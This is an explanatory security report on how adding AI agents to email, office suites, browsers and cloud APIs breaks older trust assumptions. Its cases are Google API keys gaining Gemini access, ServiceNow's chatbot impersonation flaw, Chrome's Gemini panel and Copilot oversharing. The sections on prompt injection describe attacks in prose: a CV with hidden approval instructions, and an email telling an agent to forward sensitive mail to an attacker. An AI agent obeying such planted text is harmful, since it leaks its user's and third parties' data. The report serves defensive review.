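# Adding AI agents to existing products: how earlier security and consent assumptions fail, and how to check them

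## What a product's trust model is, and what an added agent changes

Companies designed most of today's email services, office suites, browsers, phones and developer tools before AI agents existed, and are now adding agents to them. This report uses "AI agent" to mean software that uses a language model to read data and take actions on someone's behalf, such as searching, sending or editing. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says the term has no settled meaning and gives a similar definition.

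A retrofit adds an agent to a product whose makers settled its design, permissions and terms before the agent existed. Retrofits are hard to judge because they can change what the product's access controls and contract guarantee even though little visibly changes. The same people sign in, the same folders stay open to the same colleagues, and the contract often keeps its wording.

A product's trust model is the set of assumptions its security depends on about who can do what, and with which data. Software enforces some of these assumptions, for instance through a list of the people who may open a file, but not others. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed that a computer need not supply all the protection itself, since "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" can provide some of it. They also recorded a dispute over systems whose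 designers had left out protection and added some later. Sceptics doubted that anyone could successfully change such basic design decisions later.

### A mailbox and a shared drive

A purchasing clerk, for example, has a work mailbox and access to the company's shared drive. Anyone can write to the mailbox, but only the clerk can read it or send from it. Each folder on the drive has its own access list. A few folders are open to the whole company because someone picked the quickest sharing option years ago, and one of them holds a salary spreadsheet that the clerk has never come across. The company's contract with the vendor covers storing and delivering this material and filtering out spam. A fraudster who wants the bank details of the company's suppliers has to persuade the clerk by email to send them.

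Now the vendor adds an agent in a side panel, without anyone editing an access list. When the clerk asks what the company agreed with its packaging supplier, the agent searches the mailbox and the drive, reads what it finds, and drafts or sends a reply.

The agent uses delegated access, meaning it works with the clerk's own permissions. Microsoft's developer page *Understanding delegated access* explains that two separate checks must succeed. The app needs a scope, which is a named permission such as Files.Read that the user or an administrator grants, and the user needs rights to the particular file. In Microsoft's example, an app with Files.Read can open a document in the drive of its user, Alice, but not one in another person's drive. Without the scope, the app cannot open even Alice's own files.

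An app can therefore reach only what both its scopes and its user's rights allow. For a PDF viewer, that can be a small set of files. An agent meant to answer any question about the clerk's work needs scopes for all mail and all files, so it can reach nearly everything the clerk can open, including the salary spreadsheet. Vendors mean this when they say that an assistant keeps to existing permissions, as Microsoft says of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

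Both checks concern whose rights the agent is using, not whose wishes it is carrying out. When a person clicks a button, the rights and wishes are normally that person's, so designers had little reason to check them separately. Microsoft also calls delegated access a poor choice for automation that runs with no user signed in, which matters if a vendor proposes an agent that works through the inbox overnight.

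### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual way to limit an app's reach is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that an error then does less damage, and that anyone investigating a misused privilege has fewer programs to audit.

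The principle depends on knowing what the job is. The clerk's agent has no fixed job, because it must do whatever the clerk asks next, so a vendor can argue with some justification that full access to mail and files is the minimum it needs. One possible answer is to grant each permission only for the task at hand and withdraw it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its open research questions and notes that it is awkward for recurring chores, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. In other cases, the agent clearly has more access than it needs. May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain gives the example of a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's.

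Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but a program can still misuse authority it properly holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a "nearly true" case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. Staff later gave the compiler a licence to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

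Hardy looked for the faulty code and found none. The output routine was correct when it was written, but "it became wrong when we added home files license". Much the same happens in a retrofit, where a new authority makes old code unsafe even though nobody has changed it.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Tymshare's compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. The company added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify one object and carry the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no rights to the billing file has no token for it to give.

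The clerk's agent fits the pattern, except that the person who exploits it need not be a user of the system. A stranger whose only right is to send email can write instructions that the agent carries out with the clerk's authority. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because a language model receives the clerk's request and the stranger's email as one run of text.

### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

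Prompt injection is text placed in content an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call it direct when the person typing to the model supplies the text, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document, web page or email. Indirect injection matters most when adding an agent to an existing product, because existing products have many channels through which outsiders deliver text. How much it matters depends on what the software can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

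In the late 1990s, web developers met a problem that looks similar. Websites often build a query in the database language SQL by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the form can then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

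David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection, and may never have one. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve the candidate. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored values, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's CV. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for attacks. David C argues that these measures make a successful attack less likely but don't remove the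 vulnerability, because they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do when confused. The simplest rule he passes on, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the mailbox agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, which is write to the clerk. That would be safe, but it would remove much of what the vendor is selling. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may be a bad use for a language model.

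His claim is about models, and he hedges it ("very possible", "a good chance"). Controls outside the model can give firmer guarantees. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's command into a small program. A separate interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's protection as deterministic but warns that such controls alone may not balance security against usefulness. An older product would need substantial rebuilding to work this way, which a retrofit usually aims to avoid.

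### Four assumptions that agents unsettle

The people who run a product tend to assume that a credential, such as a password or the key one program presents to another, still gives access only to what it did when they issued it. They decided where to store it and whom to trust with it on that basis. If the vendor later puts an agent or a model behind the same key, the key gives access to more, but the old decisions stay in force. This happened with Google API keys that developers had placed in public web pages. Saltzer and Schroeder's general rule is that a system must update any remembered result of an authority check whenever the authority changes, but few organisations apply it to their own understanding of what a key is for.

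The salary spreadsheet rests on a different assumption, that people won't see data they are allowed to open but would struggle to find. This assumption builds up without anyone choosing it as a policy because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, someone soon complains when a mistake grants too little access, but a mistake that grants too much may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent that searches by meaning makes such data easy to find. When the clerk asks about typical pay for a role, the spreadsheet turns up in the answer, though the clerk was not snooping and would never have opened the folder. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, a 2026 article for IT staff, advises them to "assume anything broadly accessible is now broadly discoverable".

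Attachments from outsiders could always carry malware, and links could lead to fake login pages, but the text of an email did nothing until a person acted on it, and companies trained their staff accordingly. When an agent has access to the mailbox, the text alone can do harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions for the user's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. A mailbox inherently combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, and the Forum traces the danger to that combination.

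A company that signs up for an email service also assumes that its data will be processed only by the parties and for the purposes it agreed to. It agreed to let one vendor store and deliver messages. An agent may summarise those messages, draw inferences about the people in them, and send them to a model run by another company. Data protection law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned in January 2026 that agents make it harder to tell who holds which role. It also predicts that organisations will define purposes too broadly, to cover whatever an open-ended assistant might do, and that agents will process more personal information than their instructions require.

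### Four parties with different interests

The vendor decides what the agent can access and whether it is on by default. It has reason to prefer broad access and to turn the agent on by default, because an agent with little access is of little use and one that few people turn on does not repay its cost. The vendor can also reasonably argue that constant approval requests teach people to click through them, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that some approval steps create only an illusion of oversight.

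The administrator manages the company's tenant, its own area within the vendor's shared cloud service, and is responsible for the data of everyone in it. Administrators do this with admin controls, which are settings that allow, limit or block a feature for the company's users. When an agent saves a clerk half an hour, the administrator gains little, but the administrator takes the blame if data leaks. The clerk, as the user, wants to save the time and may not know that the salary spreadsheet exists until the agent quotes it.

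A supplier, job applicant or colleague whose messages sit in the clerk's account never saw the terms for the agent and has no setting to change. Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as the ability to determine whether, when and to whom one's information goes. Anyone who sends an email gives up part of that ability, but to a recipient they chose. The ICO asks whether a use of personal information fits people's reasonable expectations, and someone who wrote to the clerk before the agent existed could hardly have expected an agent to use their message. Discussions of agent security can easily overlook these people. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, users and third parties, but its examples of third parties are merchants and host sites.

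### The case that little has changed

Software always changes, and customers who reconsidered their agreement with the vendor at every release would never install one. Spam filters have scanned incoming mail for decades, and ordinary search made obscure information easier to find before language models did. Many agents receive only permissions their user already had. Petri blames embarrassing Copilot results entirely on years of neglected housekeeping, arguing that Copilot reflects a company's permissions and that those permissions were already wrong.

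*AI Agents Security*, a software developer's blog post, turns the same idea into a design rule: builders should treat the agent as an untrusted outsider with exactly its user's access, and make it use the same interfaces and pass the same validation as anyone else. A customer who persuades a shop's agent to look up a neighbour's orders then gets nothing, and any harm falls on that customer. Readers objected in the comments that this covers a user who attacks the shop, but not an outsider who attacks the user. For example, another customer's product review could contain instructions to the agent. The blogger broadly agreed, but replied that the damage is limited to the actions the builder has made available, and that a risk to one user matters less than a risk to the whole system. One reader answered that this distinction weakens when the user works inside the system, such as in a bank or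 an HR department, and the same concern applies to the purchasing clerk.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take an intermediate position. They want organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are IT systems. But they also say that an agent can significantly change the threats an existing system faces, and they recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description few companies would apply to handling their email.

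The argument that an agent is safe because permissions haven't changed seems right for an agent that reads only documents its user wrote and cannot send anything out. It is much weaker for an agent in a mailbox, where a stranger's email can set off actions that previously needed the user's consent, even if the user's permissions are the same as before.

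## Listing the old assumptions and checking credentials against them

To review a retrofit, the reviewer first has to list the promises made about the product before it had an agent. Some are easy to find in the vendor's documentation, which describes what each permission allows, and in the threat model (the security team's list of the attacks it planned for), which shows which people and programs the designers trusted. A certificate or audit report covers a named system over a stated period, so the reviewer should check whether the agent was part of that system during that period.

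Past advice to developers deserves particular care because customers build on it and rarely reread it. Vendors also edit their pages, so the wording customers followed may survive only in a web archive. Rejected bug reports are worth reading too, because a security team that closes a report as harmless is judging the product as it was then. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, repeats a claim that someone told Google in 2024 how outsiders could bypass the website restrictions on its API keys, and that Google closed the report without a fix. If the claim is true, the decision mattered much less while those keys were mostly used to load maps.

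Each assumption should go into the inventory as a statement that the agent could make false. A reviewer can test "a stranger who copies this key can read nothing private" by copying the key and trying to read private data, whereas "API keys are safe" is too vague to test. The reviewer then notes where someone stated the assumption, what people did because they believed it, and what the agent changes. What people did largely determines how hard the repair will be, because a vendor can correct its documentation in minutes but cannot take back keys that thousands of customers have published.

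The table has one entry each for the purchasing clerk's mailbox and three real products. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. Gemini is Google's family of AI models, which Google has built into a side panel in its Chrome browser.

| Assumption | Where someone stated it | What relied on it | What the agent or model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of an email does nothing until a person acts on it | Staff security training | Letting anyone write to the mailbox | The agent may follow instructions in the text |
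| A stranger who copies a Google API key can read nothing private | Google's advice to developers | Keys in public web pages and apps | Unrestricted keys also open the Gemini API |
| A caller to ServiceNow's chatbot can start only predefined workflows | The chatbot's design | Loose identity checks on outside chat channels | Agents can change records with the supposed caller's rights |
| A Chrome extension can alter web pages but not the browser | Chrome's security model | Approval of extensions with modest permissions | A web page in the Gemini panel has some of the browser's powers |

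When adding an agent makes a listed assumption false, the vendor can change the product to make it true again or tell everyone who relied on it. Google eventually did some of each with its API keys.

### Google API keys

An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to an online service. For more than a decade, Google told developers that its keys were not secrets. A key identified the customer's project so that Google knew whom to bill for a service, such as the map on a shop's website. Google's Maps instructions had developers paste the key into the page's HTML, where any visitor can read it. Google also wrote in its security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that developers "can safely embed" keys in client code, which runs on the user's device.

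Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described how this advice became dangerous. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked keys, and he set out the change in three steps:

1. A developer creates a key and puts it in a web page to show a map. At this point the key is harmless.
2. Someone enables the Gemini API, the interface through which programs use Google's models, on the same project. The key now works for Gemini as well.
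3. Nobody warns the developer that the key has gained this access.

The developer and the person who enables Gemini may be colleagues who have never discussed the key. In Leon's example, the key is a three-year-old Maps key, and a teammate wants Gemini for an internal prototype. Google's console created keys without restrictions by default, and an unrestricted key works for every API on its project, including any the customer enables later. Enabling Gemini therefore gives an unrestricted Maps key access to it. A stranger who copied such a key could read files the project's owner had stored through the Gemini API, use up the owner's quota, and run up charges.

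Leon's team searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself. One of Google's own keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team used it to successfully request a list of available models.

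The scan covered one crawl of the web and no mobile apps, so the true number was probably higher. PPC Land reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, scanned 250,000 apps and found Google API keys in 39.5 percent of them, more than 35,000 different keys in all. These figures don't show how many of the keys could reach Gemini.

### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. On 25 November Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December Google changed the report's category from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and asked for the full list of keys. Ten days later it shared a plan and began blocking exposed keys from accessing Gemini. On 13 January 2026 it classified the problem as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ". Google was still working on the underlying cause when Leon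 published in late February.

Google changed its documentation more slowly than its classification. PPC Land noted that the Firebase checklist, which Google updated on 26 February, still described the keys as not secret and had no caveat for projects that use Gemini. That description was still true of many Firebase keys. Firebase automatically restricts the keys it creates to Firebase-related services, according to *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, a firm that scans websites for such leaks. But a reader with an old unrestricted key could not have learned from the checklist that their key was different.

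Google made the main repairs in stages. On 7 May 2026 it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused. According to Abbi Labs, new keys from AI Studio, Google's site for building with Gemini, were "auth keys" from 28 May, a separate type that works only with Gemini by default. On 19 June, almost seven months after the first report, Google stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. Truffle Security accepted in *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) that this closed the core flaw, because enabling Gemini no longer turns an old Maps key into a Gemini key.

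Google also planned to reject all keys of the older type, including restricted ones, in September 2026. Abbi Labs updated its guide on 29 November and still mentioned only the rejection of unrestricted keys, so it is unclear whether Google kept to the September date.

### The bills

Meanwhile, customers were reporting large charges. The most detailed account is the forum thread *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) by Lúcio, who runs the website of his family's tyre shop in Brazil and normally paid Google about $44 a month. He says he created an unrestricted Maps key in June 2021 and approved the Gemini API in December 2025 while building a small internal app. On 10 June 2026, nine days before Google's cut-off, strangers used the Maps key to make about 594,000 Gemini requests in two hours. Google charged his card $7,500, and another $6,500 was pending. Its billing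 system had raised the amount it would charge him, four times in 31 minutes.

Lúcio took his figures from Google's logs and offered to share the exports, which makes his account stronger than most. Another customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026), traced a similar bill to a 2018 Maps key in a project that never went into production. Google approved an adjustment of $19,522.33 on 24 August but had not processed it by 10 September.

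TechRadar reports two cases from the security firm CloudSEK, which attributes them to public keys that had gained Gemini access. A solo developer revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but Google's billing data lagged and the charges had already reached $15,400. A Japanese company faced about $128,000 in charges even though it had restricted which internet addresses could connect. Truffle Security also repeats a developer's claim, made in its chat community, of a $1 million bill, but a single chat message is weak evidence.

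These bills do not all have the same cause. Techzine describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose stolen key led to $82,314 of Gemini charges on 11 and 12 February 2026, compared with their normal $180 a month. How the thieves got the key is not established, although commentators often cite this case alongside the old Maps keys. Some people who posted in the two forum threads had probably lost keys originally made for Gemini, including one who had pushed an AI Studio app to the code-sharing site GitHub.

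AI credential theft is also a wider criminal business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who run models on other people's accounts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises that report's findings, including charges above $100,000 in a single day and victims at several cloud providers. A large Gemini bill therefore isn't enough to show that an old key gained new powers. Lúcio's logs are stronger evidence because they record when he created the key, when he enabled Gemini, and which key the strangers used.

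### Escalation or misconfiguration

Privilege escalation means gaining more authority than one is supposed to have. If the customers had simply set up their keys badly, most of the responsibility would be theirs, and Google's first reply would look reasonable. Some evidence supports that view. Google's Maps documentation included the line "Remember to restrict the API key before using it in production", and its console displayed a warning about unauthorised use. The customer, not Google, enabled Gemini on the project, and an unrestricted key then gave access to it. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, which advises customers, the Google engineer Yankulin similarly observes that API keys are easy to use and just as easy to use unsafely.

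A Google API restriction lists the services a key may use, so a key limited to Maps in 2021 would not have worked with anything Google launched later, including Gemini. Customers who followed the Maps reminder and restricted their keys to particular services were safe. Lúcio is therefore not quite right to reply that nobody in 2021 could have failed to restrict a key against a service that did not yet exist.

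The developer's better argument is that when he left the key unrestricted, the risk was that a stranger would use his Maps quota. Google later changed what the key could access without telling him, so the same omission exposed private files and expensive models. Google did remind developers to restrict their keys, but it also told them that keys were not secrets, and it left keys unrestricted by default. Google's own staff had publicly exposed a key that could access Gemini, so it is hard to blame ordinary customers for carelessness.

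Lúcio also argues that Google would not have changed the system if it had been working as intended. That is weak evidence, because companies often tighten rules to protect careless customers. Google's classification of 13 January is stronger evidence, because its security team first took the opposite view and changed its mind after seeing the examples.

On balance, "privilege escalation" fairly describes what happened with keys that customers published before Gemini existed. The harm depended on customers leaving those keys unrestricted, but Google made that omission dangerous by accepting the keys for Gemini without a warning. The description fits less well when a developer already using Gemini created a new unrestricted key, saw the console's warning and published the key anyway.

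### ServiceNow's chatbot

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a workflow that a developer defined in advance, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees don't have to log in to ServiceNow. When ServiceNow added AI agents, it built new channels on the same interface so that outside agents could communicate with its own.

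AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, found that ServiceNow had shipped these channels with the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone who had the secret could pass as a user by supplying that user's email address, without a password or a second login step.

AppOmni rates the risk from this weakness alone as "relatively minimal", because an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. The agents made it critical, since an impostor could have an agent act with an administrator's rights. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer could create records in any table, including those for user accounts and roles. AppOmni also found that callers could run any active agent through the chatbot interface, even one the customer had never deployed to a channel.

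The old assumption was that a caller could start only predefined workflows, which made a loose identity check tolerable. ServiceNow introduced the shared secret along with the new channels, so the flaw was partly a new mistake, not just an outdated assumption. In its advisory, carried in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420*, ServiceNow says an impostor can do only what the impersonated user may do. Vendors cite the same limit when they say an agent keeps to its user's permissions, but it offers little protection once the system has authenticated a stranger as the user.

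AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow fixed most of its hosted systems a week later, gave patches to customers who host their own, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. It disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

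Customers who run their own copy need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of the AI agents application and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the chatbot interface. AppOmni lists the AI agents application as vulnerable from version 5.0.24, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the catalogue entry that ServiceNow filed, starts at 5.0.26. The earlier number is the safer one to use when checking an old installation.

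AppOmni warns that the patch does not make every configuration safe, because customers can build their own channels and agents. It advises them to require a second login step before a channel links an outside caller to an account, to approve each agent before use, and to remove unused agents.

### Chrome's Gemini panel

Chrome allows browser extensions, which are small add-on programs, to change web pages if they have the right permission. Ad blockers work this way. Chrome keeps extensions away from the browser's own components. According to Anti-Abuse, Google added Gemini to Chrome in a panel in September 2025. The panel loads the same Gemini web app that a user can open in an ordinary tab, but there Chrome also lets the app take screenshots, read local files, and use the camera and microphone, among other extra powers.

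Extensions were allowed to alter the Gemini app in a tab, which was fairly harmless. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own business browser, found that an extension could also alter the app in the panel and so gain the panel's extra powers. The failed assumption was that anything an extension could alter was only a web page.

An attacker still had to get the user to install a malicious extension, and the user had to open the panel. Unit 42 says security specialists often take little interest in extension attacks because the user must first install the extension. That reasoning is weaker once the browser has the panel, because a very ordinary permission could now give an extension access to the user's files. A company that had approved an extension in the summer of 2025 because it could only alter web pages had no obvious reason to review it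 again in the autumn.

Unit 42 reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026 in Chrome 143.0.7499.192. According to Anti-Abuse's summary, the US National Vulnerability Database attributes the flaw to Chrome's failure to properly enforce its rules on a component that displays web content. The fix restored the old boundary, and users only had to update their browser. Google could not fix the API keys as easily, because customers' websites and programs depended on them.

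### Comparing the remedies

Giving each service separate credentials addresses the cause most directly. If Gemini never accepts Maps keys, a published Maps key stays harmless whatever else the customer enables. Google's older keys identify only a project, but each auth key belongs to a service account, which identifies a program, so Google can set permissions for that program.

Replacing keys creates work for customers and can break existing tools. In the forum thread *AQ. prefix API key returns 401*, a developer reported that Google's own Python library rejected the new keys. The developer asked for the old kind back, but was told that AI Studio would issue only the new kind and was given a form for reporting compatibility problems.

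A separate key can still leak. Abbi Labs warns that developers who ask an AI coding tool for a quick Gemini feature may end up with the secret key in code that every visitor downloads. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, recommends that most customers avoid permanent keys and use credentials that expire quickly. Vendors also need to separate credentials between customers as well as between services, because ServiceNow's agent channels had a secret of their own, but it was the same for every customer.

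Scoped defaults, which limit a new key to one service unless its owner widens it, take less work and disrupt little, but they don't protect existing keys. When Lúcio enabled Gemini, AI Studio created new keys limited to Gemini, while his 2021 key stayed unrestricted and gained access to Gemini. Google's console now also requires at least one API restriction on each new key, which would have prevented his problem had it applied in 2021.

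Notifying owners helps if the notice reaches the right person in time. Google told developers about the June cut-off in advance, but Lúcio says its email about unrestricted keys reached him only after the attack. It would have been better to warn him in December 2025, when AI Studio asked him to approve the Gemini API. That screen could have listed the old keys about to gain access, so he would have seen them before deciding. Later emails about a project that someone abandoned in 2018 may not reach anyone.

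An audit of old keys can find problems that notices miss. Leon advises customers to check every project for the Generative Language API (the Gemini API's formal name), then look for keys that are unrestricted or that list it among their permitted services. Leon recommends starting with the oldest keys, which are the most likely to be public under the old advice, and replacing any exposed key that can reach Gemini. The audit is best done in the Google Cloud console, because AI Studio does not show all of a customer's projects by default and displays at most 100 keys.

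Leon also wants Google to audit the affected keys itself and notify their owners, though he concedes this would be "a monumental task". Google knows which keys are unrestricted and which projects use Gemini, but it cannot easily tell which keys customers have published, so it has to search for leaked ones, as it began doing in December 2025.

Refusing unrestricted keys at the Gemini API protected more people than Google's other measures, because it worked even for owners who didn't read their emails or audit their keys. It could also break legitimate programs, which may explain why Google gave notice first and began with dormant keys. A vendor planning a retrofit now could avoid much of this trouble by having the new service refuse every credential created before the service existed, unless the owner opts that credential in. This rule would not have prevented the Chrome flaw, because the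 page got its extra powers from the panel it loaded in, not from a credential.

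## Tracing what the agent can read

Checking old credentials shows who else can get into a service. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent can read when everyone has signed in properly. That means finding out whose identity the agent runs under, which data stores it searches, what it remembers afterwards, and what it sends off the user's device or to other companies.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful first case because Microsoft documents it in detail. Microsoft announced this assistant for Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs in March 2023. Customers' emails and files were already on Microsoft's servers, with many of the files in SharePoint, its service for shared documents.

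### How Copilot finds an answer

Copilot uses delegated access. Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a report on a trial at the Norwegian university NTNU, call it a clone of the user. Suppose the purchasing clerk asks Copilot what the company pays its warehouse supervisors. Microsoft describes five steps:

1. The office program sends the clerk's question to Copilot.
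2. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the company's emails, files, chats and calendars, along with an index of their contents. It adds the relevant text it finds to the question.
3. Copilot sends the expanded question to a language model.
4. The model returns a response.
5. Copilot consults Graph and the index again to finish the response, then passes it back to the program.

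The permission check happens during the search. Copilot retrieves only content the clerk may at least view, so the model never receives a file the clerk has no right to open.

This search is better than the old one because Microsoft's "semantic index" stores each piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. In Microsoft's example, a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor also gets matches for words such as "elated" and "amazed". Microsoft builds the index automatically, and administrators cannot turn it off, although they can exclude particular sites.

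One index covers text-based SharePoint files across the whole tenant, and each user also has an index of their own mailbox and the documents they work with. How a file was shared therefore affects whether the agent can find it. If the salary spreadsheet is on a SharePoint site open to all staff, the agent can find it when answering the clerk's question. If a colleague only created a link that works for everyone in the company, Microsoft says that this does not add the file to the tenant-wide index, and that the file enters a user's own index only when that user follows the link.

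Copilot may still be able to read shared mailboxes and archived mail, even though Microsoft lists them as unsupported by the semantic index. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), an article from an independent guide for administrators, notes that Copilot can work without the semantic index because it relies on ordinary search. A safer check than Microsoft's list is to put a file or message with an invented project name in each store and ask Copilot about the project.

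### What Copilot keeps and what it sends elsewhere

Copilot stores each question and response, with the citations, as the user's interaction history. If Copilot quotes the salary spreadsheet and the company then restricts access to the folder, the figures can remain in that history until the user deletes it or a retention policy removes it.

Copilot also has a memory, which it uses to personalise later answers. This memory includes details inferred from past chats, and Microsoft keeps it in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* describes another kind of memory, in which a language model summarises the user's emails, chats and meetings. Copilot keeps each summary for as long as the source material is available. The notice warns that summaries may be wrong, so a colleague's mailbox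 can hold an inaccurate account of a conversation without the other participants ever seeing that account.

For a cloud service like Copilot, the boundary to check is the edge of the vendor's systems. Microsoft said in 2024 that questions, retrieved data and responses stayed within Microsoft 365, except when Copilot used plugins (add-ons that connect it to other services) or web search. In Microsoft's example, a user mentions possibly acquiring a company called Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. Copilot sends Microsoft's Bing search engine only the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without identifying the user or the user's company. These queries reveal much less than the original question, but Microsoft's data protection agreement for business customers did not cover them.

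Any map drawn in 2024 is now out of date. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some Copilot services in June 2026. A subprocessor is another company that a vendor uses to process its customers' data. Since 24 July, OpenAI's own infrastructure has been able to handle some requests from eligible commercial customers that previously went to Microsoft's. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Administrators can disable the OpenAI service or limit it to certain groups.

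Third-party apps need a separate check, because an administrator who has traced what Copilot can access may still know little about what an added app can access. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) examined more than 8,000 apps that connect to Microsoft 365 in *Lost in Permissions* and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Many requested access across the whole tenant.

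### Why old sharing mistakes matter more

SharePoint permissions tend to widen over time. Microsoft lists common causes, including sites open to the whole organisation, default sharing options set to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. SharePoint also has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which lets an employee share something with all staff in one step. Petri adds that people who change roles keep access to their old team's files "for a while", and nobody removes it.

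Suppose a company has 300 employees, each of whom is allowed to open 60,000 shared files. But 150 of these files, including the salary spreadsheet, are open to everyone only by mistake. The clerk has never opened any of the 150.

| Hypothetical count for the clerk | Files |
|---|---|
| Files the clerk may open | 60,000 |
| Files the clerk has ever opened | 1,200 |
| Files Copilot can search for one question | 60,000 |
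| Files one answer draws on | 10 |

Before Copilot, the clerk could open 58,800 unfamiliar files, and one in 392 was sensitive. If every employee opened one unfamiliar file a month at random, someone would open a sensitive one about nine times a year.

Copilot picks only ten of the 60,000 files, but they are the ones that match the question, so someone who asks about pay gets files about pay. Suppose each employee asks five questions per working day, and one question in 1,000 concerns something in the 150 files. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to 375,000 questions and about 375 exposures. The one-in-1,000 rate is a guess, but it would have to fall to about one in 40,000 before Copilot caused as few exposures as browsing did. A company can replace these numbers with figures from its own sharing reports and usage logs.

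### How common oversharing is

Most published measurements come from companies that sell a remedy. Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations and says that 90 percent had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot, with an average of more than 25,000 folders exposed this way. Only one organisation in ten had labelled its files. Varonis sells software that finds and removes such access, and the report ends by offering readers a free assessment. The report doesn't explain how Varonis chose the organisations, and a few very large ones could raise the average considerably.

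The report also calculates that 2,000 employees asking 20 questions a day would create 200,000 "chances" of exposure a week. That figure is the total number of questions, so it doesn't measure how many would find a sensitive file.

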